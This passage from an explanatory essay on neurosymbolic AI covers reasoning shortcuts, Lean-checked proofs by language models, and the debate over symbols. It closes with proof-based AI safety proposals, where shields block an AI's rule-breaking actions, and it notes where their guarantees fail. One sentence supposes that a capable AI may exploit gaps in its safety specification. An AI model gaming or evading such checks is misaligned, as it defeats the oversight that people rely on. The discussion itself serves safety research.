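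| | End-to-end | Guided | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move (%) | 87.0 | 59.6 | 99.0 |
| Success with three blocks (%) | 34.0 | 0 | 95.0 |
| Success with four blocks (%) | 0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

More reliable movements, rather than symbolic planning, explain most of the neurosymbolic system's advantage in the three-block game. The game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed about 38% of the time (0.87^7), close to the end-to-end system's 34%. If each succeeds 99% of the time, all seven succeed about 93% of the time, close to the neurosymbolic system's 95%. Duggan and colleagues also report that the end-to-end system failed mainly because it executed moves poorly, for example by missing grasps, and not because it chose them in the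 wrong order.

Planning mattered more in the four-block game, which none of the systems had seen in training. This game takes 15 moves, so the end-to-end system, which made each move correctly 87% of the time, should have won about 12% of its games. It won none, apparently because it repeated the three-block game, which starts by moving the top block to the right instead of the middle. The guided system made the same mistake even though it received the correct instruction.

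These results come from one puzzle and one large model. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) uses π0.5, the successor to π0, as a baseline for a four-disk puzzle on a real robot arm. Large general models can also do some of the planning. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, the rules and pictures of the start and goal. It produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest.

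A symbolic plan can also help a large robot model that still controls the movements itself. *NS-VLA* (2026) breaks each instruction into a sequence of stages and indicates to the network which stage is active. On a real arm, this system succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for a similar model without the plan. With so few trials, the margin of error on the 20-point gain is about 14 points.

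### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns from street scenes labelled only "stop" or "go". If the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the rule still gives "stop", so training has no error to correct. The car stops when it should, but its explanation cites a red light that isn't there.

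The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. When a pedestrian is ahead, the network outputs only a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

This is a reasoning shortcut, like reading every digit as 0 in the addition task where the sum was also an image. Labeling the sum with its true value, such as 9, would have ruled out that shortcut, because two zeros cannot add up to 9. But the label would not distinguish 4 + 5 from 3 + 6.

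In a reasoning shortcut, a symbol refers to the wrong thing, even though the rules may be correct and the answers perfect. A related problem in image models is concept leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

### Counting the possible meanings

The formal account compares what is in a scene with what the network reports. Let g stand for the true concepts, α(g) for the network's report and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The system answers every training case correctly if

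β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended solution is α(g) = g, meaning that the network reports what is there. Every other solution is a reasoning shortcut. For the car, the possibilities are:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Correct action | Reports that give this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go | 1 |
| No | Yes | Stop | 3 |
| Yes | No | Stop | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | 3 |

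The network's report for each row can vary independently, so there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. More scenes would not reduce this number, because the table already includes every combination. In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of solutions by M^M, so ten combinations would multiply it by ten billion.

The count assumes that the network can learn any mapping, that each image determines its concepts, and that the concepts determine the answer. It doesn't depend on how the system uses the rule, so DeepProbLog, semantic loss and abductive learning all have the same shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already argued that the problem was not specific to DeepProbLog.

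If the intended solution is the only one, a system with perfect answers must have the right symbols, provided it cannot become more confident by hedging between readings that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this condition. But checking for shortcuts can be hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One example is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every set of rules, that none exists.

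### Label accuracy against concept accuracy

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested how often networks learn shortcuts. They used DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks (which apply the rules in fuzzy logic). The tasks included adding two digits and finding the parity of three bits. The training data included every combination, and the researchers kept only models whose answers were nearly perfect, 30 for each method. Every model had learned a shortcut on the parity task, and between 83% and 100% had on the addition task.

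Using the same network to process each digit separately removed all of these shortcuts. A network that processes both digits together can label "3 and 1" as "1 and 3" without changing the sum. When it processes them separately, it must assign a digit the same label in both positions. This also works for the parity task, since a network that swapped 0 and 1 everywhere would get the parity of three bits wrong. But a developer can't divide a street scene in advance into a part with the pedestrian and a part with the traffic light.

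Reading each digit separately also fails if the training data leave out too many combinations. A second experiment used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. If 4 and 8 appeared only with each other, for example, a network could read them as 3 and 9 and still get 12. Semantic loss had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits. F1 combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

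*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests in a suite called rsbench, which includes a tool that counts a task's shortcuts before training. For the parity of three bits, the tool found 24 shortcuts with a complete training set and 192 with a single training example.

The researchers also compared neurosymbolic systems with other networks on three tasks. The first used the restricted digit pairs, the second asked whether coloured shapes in two or more pictures fitted the same pattern, and the third used simulated street scenes. Each cell gives the F1 score for answers, then for concepts, except in the last column, which gives the answer score when the driving rules changed to the ambulance rules.

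| System | Digits | Shapes | Driving | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

Only the first two systems had the correct rules, and their concept scores were still low. The concept bottleneck, which learned from labels for a few of the concepts, had the best concept scores but often gave wrong answers, probably because its linear last step was too simple for these tasks. CLIP, a large network that other researchers had trained on images and text, gave better answers than the neurosymbolic systems on shapes and driving. It also did best on the ambulance task without any rules. That suggests that good image features mattered more in this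 test than having the right rules. (For CLIP and the ordinary network, the researchers extracted the concepts with a post-hoc method, which may have made those scores too low.)

### Labelling some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the network's symbols with their intended meanings. Correctly labelling every concept in every training scene leaves only the intended solution, but it takes a lot of human work. Takemura and colleagues showed that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. In the worst case, someone has to label every ambiguous position.

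On the restricted digit pairs, a few labels were not enough on their own. Marconato and colleagues combined them with two penalties. The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all ten digits equally often. The reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the image from the reported digit and the handwriting style, which is difficult if the first network reports two different digits as the same one. The table gives F1 scores for sums, then for digits.

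| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Some concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Labels, entropy and reconstruction | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The remedies worked less well with semantic loss, probably because a separate neural layer predicts the sum. That layer can learn the right answers even when the reported digits are wrong.

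The researchers then tried DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images. The system has to decide whether a car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right, using 21 yes-or-no concepts and rules that people wrote.

| System | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
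| Concept bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels made the symbols much more accurate but lowered the action score by about three points. Some of the labels were wrong, especially those needed for left turns. The concept bottleneck did slightly better on both measures than DeepProbLog with the two remedies. However, the bottleneck has no written rules, and information can bypass its named concepts through the unnamed ones.

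### Training on several tasks at once

A second task can rule out meanings that the first allows. If two digits add up to 4, they can be 0 and 4, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2. If their product is also known to be 3, they must be 1 and 3.

Marconato and colleagues tested this with only three pairs of digits. All three methods had concept scores of about zero when trained on sums alone, and between 38 and 78 when trained on products alone. Training on both raised the scores to between 98 and 99.8, without any concept labels.

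The same idea would help the car. Suppose it also trains on the ambulance rules and is always told whether there is an emergency. A scene with only a red light now needs a different response from a scene with only a pedestrian, so the network can't confuse them. Four of the 27 solutions remain, and they differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the action under either set of rules. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and separates the meanings that matter.

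### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

If labels and extra tasks are unavailable, a system can at least show which symbols are ambiguous. For example, two networks might always choose the right action even though one classifies pedestrians correctly and the other classifies them as red lights. For a scene with one pedestrian, averaging their outputs gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, so the user can see that the training data do not determine what the symbols mean.

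A single DeepProbLog network can't represent this uncertainty without lowering the probability of the action. If it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" independent probabilities of 0.5, there would be a 25% chance of neither, and the probability of "stop" would fall from 1 to 0.75. Two separate networks avoid this because each gives "stop" a probability of 1.

In 2024 some of the same researchers introduced BEARS, which trains several networks and favours differences in the concepts they predict. It made the systems' confidence in their concepts more realistic without reducing the accuracy of their answers, and it helped identify which concepts were most worth labelling. BEARS doesn't correct wrong concepts, and it can fail to flag them if all the networks learn the same shortcut.

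### How large the tested systems were

Most of these tests are small. The digit images are 28 pixels square, and the shape task's images are 64 pixels square with three shapes each. BDD-OIA is much larger, with images of 1,280 by 720 pixels and about two million possible combinations of its 21 concepts. The rsbench counting tool doesn't cover it. But BDD-OIA has only 16,082 training images and four actions, while ImageNet has about 80 times as many images and 1,000 categories. None of the neurosymbolic systems in these experiments matched a large network on a perceptual task as broad as ImageNet.

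Delvecchio and colleagues compared published results on more realistic tasks in language and vision. They left out synthetic tasks because researchers often design these around the strengths of their own method. Most scores in the table are accuracy or F1 percentages, but the scores for dialogue replies are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Neurosymbolic | Black box |
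|---|---|---|
| Finding relations between entities in a document | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| Checking factual claims | 70.3 | 90.3 |
| Detecting fake news from text and images | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Answering common-sense questions about time | 69.0 | 79.5 |
| Completing dialogues that involve time | 71.5 | 65.0 |
| Writing replies in task-based dialogues | 10.6 | 20.0 |
| Answering questions about 3D scenes | 67.0 | 77.5 |

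The neurosymbolic systems led on two of the seven tasks, but only the comparison on finding relations is fair. On the other task, dialogues that involve time, the two systems' scores come from different measures, and the black box was GPT-3.5.

Some of the losses in accuracy may have causes other than the rules. The fake-news system labels a post fake if its image is manipulated, conflicts with the text, or comes from another context. It was slightly less accurate than the black box, and Delvecchio and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the black box's newer vision models. The fact-checking system was trained on a small set of labelled examples, while its competitor could learn from unlabelled text. The survey covers work up to 2024, and large models have improved greatly since then.

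Some newer systems use a large network for perception instead of competing with one. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the few facts relevant to a household task, and a symbolic search plans the actions. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated home environment and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, far more than when the model chose actions directly from its visual input. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026) turns a model's descriptions of images into explicit programs, and these programs also outperformed asking the model directly.

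A large pre-trained model already associates words such as "pedestrian" with images, so it may be less likely than an untrained network to give a symbol an arbitrary meaning. But Marra and colleagues warn that a system built using a pre-trained model to name concepts can inherit that model's mistakes about what the names mean.

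## Language models that use provers, solvers and programs

The vision-language models that pass facts to a planner are an example of the most widely used kind of neurosymbolic system, in which a large network proposes a plan, a proof or a program and a symbolic tool checks or runs it. The network is as opaque as any other, but people may not need to understand it if they can check its output. Checking works best in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof.

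### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how it combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies written rules of geometry:

1. The engine derives every statement it can from the premises.
2. If the theorem is not among them, the language model adds a new point to the figure.
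3. The engine runs again with the new point, and the two take turns until the engine reaches the theorem or the program hits a limit.

In one example, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets stuck, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The proof doesn't depend on why the model chose D, because the engine justifies every later step by a rule.

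The engine also produced the training data. The researchers ran it on nearly a billion random sets of premises and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used points that the theorem didn't mention, and the model learned from these proofs to add such points. The table shows how many of 30 olympiad problems different combinations solved.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
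| GPT-4 alone, writing proofs in ordinary language | 0 |
| Engine with geometry rules | 7 |
| Engine with geometry rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine, with points chosen by hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An older method, which turns each problem into equations, solved ten of the 30. It could settle them all given enough time, but it doesn't produce a proof that a person can follow. AlphaGeometry does, and its proof of a 2004 olympiad problem showed that the theorem was more general than the problem had suggested, because the proof never used one of the premises in the translated version.

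AlphaProof extended the approach beyond geometry. It uses Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs, whose core program (the kernel) checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A network reads what the proof has established and what remains to be shown, suggests several next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. Lean tries each step, and a search program uses the estimates to decide which branch to continue.

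To train the network, the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Even inaccurate translations were useful, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of any statement, including one that doesn't match the original problem.

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, taking two to three days on each. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the remaining problem, which was on geometry. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

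### General models with a proof checker

By 2026, general language models could do better even without special training in theorem proving. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used a simple loop in which a model edits a Lean file, Lean returns errors and unfinished goals, and the model tries again. When the model submits a proof, a separate program compares the result with the original theorem. If the proof fails, a model summarises the attempt for the next round.

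With GPT-5.5, this loop proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate contest. *Eureka* (2026) also reports 670, using a model that anyone can download. AlphaProof had proved 56% of a held-out part of the collection, using about 500 processor-days per problem. A newer model in the h1 loop proved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of theorems and open problems written in Lean, gives some idea of how much the checker helps. The table shows the share of 100 statements that each of three models proved in a single attempt without feedback and with Lean tools.

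| Model | Without Lean feedback (%) | With Lean tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6 | 68 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7 | 59 |

Some of this gain comes from having more than one try, which would help even without a checker. But a system that makes several tries also needs a way to identify which ones worked, and Lean can check each one definitively.

Language models can also translate existing proofs into Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. By November, Anthropic's researchers could repeat the translation in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 working years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the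 Lean Theorem Prover*.

The largest release of new results came on October 6, 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had attempted. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by its commercial ChatGPT Pro service.

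Fewer than half of these papers came with computer-checkable code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard puts the share with some Lean code at about 45%. Leech and colleagues report a complete Lean proof for 42%, and Quanta Magazine gives about a third. The counts may differ because of what each source counted as a proof. OpenAI also said it would keep adding code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

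### What a checked proof guarantees

A person can trust a checked proof without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have rejected a proof with that mistake.

The check doesn't make the search easier to understand. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Even a complete record might not help much, since one successful run by Moalla and colleagues went through 1,123 rounds of summarising and starting again.

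The proof itself may also be too long to read. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents a proof with 43.1 million lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take 16 months. A reader can inspect any line, just as they can inspect any term in a GAM with thousands of terms, but a computer has already confirmed that all the parts of the proof fit together. People can sometimes turn a formal proof into a readable one. For example, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is an ordinary mathematical paper based on a Lean proof that an AI system found.

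Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by urgency, with a proof that it works, and the specification requires only that each patient in the output be at least as urgent as the next. Lean would accept a proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no patient in the wrong place.

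The hospital can also require the output to contain exactly the same patients as the input. That rules out the empty list, but if two patients are equally urgent, the program may still put the later arrival first. Nobody thought to forbid this, though the hospital probably didn't want it either.

Mathematicians make similar mistakes. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Moalla and colleagues found another error in *Formal Conjectures*, where the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture had left out a condition. Their system disproved that version, although the conjecture itself had been proved two decades earlier.

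Both of those statements claimed too much, so nobody could have proved them, and a disproof reveals the error. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous because the system proves it and appears to have succeeded. An audit of the 100 statements in the table above found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were no easier to prove, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, but experts had reviewed these statements.

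Reviewing a statement can be quick or very slow. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's Lean statement of a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Buzzard estimates that a reader must check about 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

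Most predictions in medicine and lending, such as whether a particular patient will survive or a borrower will repay, cannot be proved. A proof can establish only properties of the model, for example that a longer credit history never raises the predicted risk. Rudin's team built this property into its additive model for the FICO challenge without using a theorem prover.

### Programs that language models write

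For prediction, having the language model write a program may be more useful. Yang and colleagues describe methods such as PAL, in which a language model turns a question into a short Python program and the computer runs it. Suppose a lender asks how much of a $12,000 interest-free loan remains after 17 payments of $385. The model might write "12000 − 17 × 385", and the computer returns $5,455. Anyone can check that line, but as with the invoice software, they can't use it to check whether the model read the records correctly.

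Other methods translate the question into logic for a solver, or into a planning problem. In Chain of Code, the language model writes a program and predicts the output of any line that the computer can't run, which makes that line a black box again.

In these systems, the language model writes a new program for each question, so it is involved in every answer. It could instead write one program that handles every case without it. A lender could ask for ten rules that predict default, test them on past loans and never use the language model again. The rules would be a transparent model even though an opaque network wrote them, because people could follow them without understanding the network, just as they can follow the arrest rule without understanding CORELS.

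Knauer, Koddenbrock and colleagues did something similar in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024), asking language models to write decision trees from general knowledge, without training data. On some small tables, these trees were more accurate than trees learned from the data. Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar had a language model combine and alter trees over many generations in *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025), much as symbolic regression does with formulas. They reported better trees than existing methods found. Full searches for small trees take so much computation that a good guess about where to look could help a lot. But single trees are often less accurate than the best black boxes, so beating other trees doesn't show that a tree can match those models.

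A language model can also add columns to a table by writing a line of code for each. The right column can make a model much smaller, as a count of ones did for the parity tree. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter tested such columns on 14 data sets in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (2023). The new columns raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822, about as much as switching from logistic regression to a random forest on the same data. The columns were readable, but the model that used them was a black box, so the experiment doesn't show how well a GAM would do with them.

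Singh, Askari and colleagues kept the final model transparent in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training* (2023). Their method classifies text, for instance as a good or bad review. A language model converts each short phrase into an embedding e, and training finds a set of weights w for the sum of the embeddings:

score = w · (e₁ + e₂ + …) = w · e₁ + w · e₂ + …

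Each product on the right is a single number for one phrase. After training, the program can store these numbers in a table and discard the language model. If "not very" has −1.5 and "very good" has +1.1, the review "not very good" scores −0.4 and counts as negative. A concept bottleneck needs a network to recognise its concepts in every new case, but this program only has to look up phrases.

The method was more accurate than the same kind of model without embeddings. It sometimes beat GPT-J, a language model with six billion learned numbers, while using 10,000 times fewer. At about 600,000 learned numbers, the model is still too large for a person to read in full, though they could check the phrases in one review. GPT-J dates from 2021, and current language models are far stronger.

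Tests on public data may overstate the accuracy of any method that relies on a language model. Bordt, Nori and colleagues showed in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) that language models had memorised several popular tabular datasets. A model that has seen the test cases can write rules that fit them better than they fit new ones. A lender could avoid this problem by testing the rules on its own unpublished loan records.

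### Marcus, Sutton and the place of symbols

Researchers disagree about what the success of these tools shows about neurosymbolic AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit symbols to reason reliably. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that leading language models did better when they could run Python code. A Python interpreter manipulates symbols by stated rules, so he counts these systems as neurosymbolic even if their developers don't.

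In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed the history of AI in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field first built human knowledge of the task into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that used more computation, namely learning and search, eventually worked better. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in such knowledge.

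A third view is that symbols are useful but don't have to be built into a network. Browning and LeCun argued in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022) that a system can learn to manipulate symbols, as people do at school. On this view, a language model that writes Python would resemble a person using a calculator.

Results in mathematics partly support both positions. AlphaGeometry relied on rules written for geometry, and its engine solved 14 of the 30 problems without a neural network. Two years later, general models no longer needed a specialised engine. Moalla and colleagues tested Sutton's idea on theorem proving by comparing their simple loop with systems whose steps people had prescribed, such as dividing a theorem into lemmas for separate agents. With the same language model, the loop proved 598 Putnam problems at about $1.08 each, and a system with prescribed steps proved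 597 at about $1.47 each.

But the simple loop still contains Lean, which is a symbolic program. Hales describes a library for Lean with 2.5 million lines, written by more than 700 people. Moalla and colleagues also found that a model's cost and success depended largely on how efficiently it could use Lean. The loop works without human advice on how to search for a proof, but it still uses formal rules to check whether a proof is valid.

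OpenAI's October papers are harder for Marcus to count as successes for neurosymbolic AI. More than half had no Lean code, so the model apparently didn't need a proof checker to find those results. It may still have learned from one during training, since Marra and colleagues note that developers also use theorem provers and solvers to supply training signals.

Whether these systems are called neurosymbolic matters little for transparency, because in all of them the symbolic part is a separate tool, and the network that controls its use is no more readable than before. Marcus could be right that symbols are indispensable, but that would not make any language model easier to understand.

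### Proposals to base safety on proof

Checking might make powerful AI systems safe even if they remain black boxes, as it might replace understanding in mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

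A warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop. If it always detects a person standing 1.5 metres ahead and starts braking within a quarter of a second, it travels at most half a metre before braking and stops just in time. A verifier could prove this for any program that brakes on detection, however the rest of the robot's software works.

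However, the proof depends on the accuracy of its world model. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, it needs 2 metres to stop and hits the person. It also hits anyone its camera fails to recognise, and a person who walks towards it leaves less room than the proof assumed. Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof is about symbols and that the gap between the symbols and the physical world grows with the complexity of the threat. Engineers can model a braking robot quite well, but nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

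The specification raises the same difficulty as the hospital's sorting program, with much higher stakes. "Do no serious harm" is harder to write down as a specification than "never touch a person" because it covers effects that people would struggle to list. A capable AI system searching for ways to meet a specification may also be more likely than a careless programmer to find the gaps in it.

Supporters of the approach accept that it may not cover everything at once. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the quality of each part as a matter of degree, and a cautious world model can allow for wet floors by assuming the worst. Marra and colleagues describe a related method called shielding, in which a symbolic program checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks any that breaks a rule. They acknowledge that a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment,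 and that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder. Where a full guarantee isn't feasible, they suggest certifying single components or giving guarantees that hold only under stated conditions.

Another common objection, that proofs about real software take too much expert labour, is now much weaker. *Eureka*'s language model completed 850 of 866 program-verification tasks, and its developers offer it as a public service. Proofs that need little expert labour make verification practical for software whose requirements people can state exactly, such as a file format or a sorting routine. They help much less with the warehouse robot, where the hard part is finding out whether the floor is wet and whether the camera has detected everyone.
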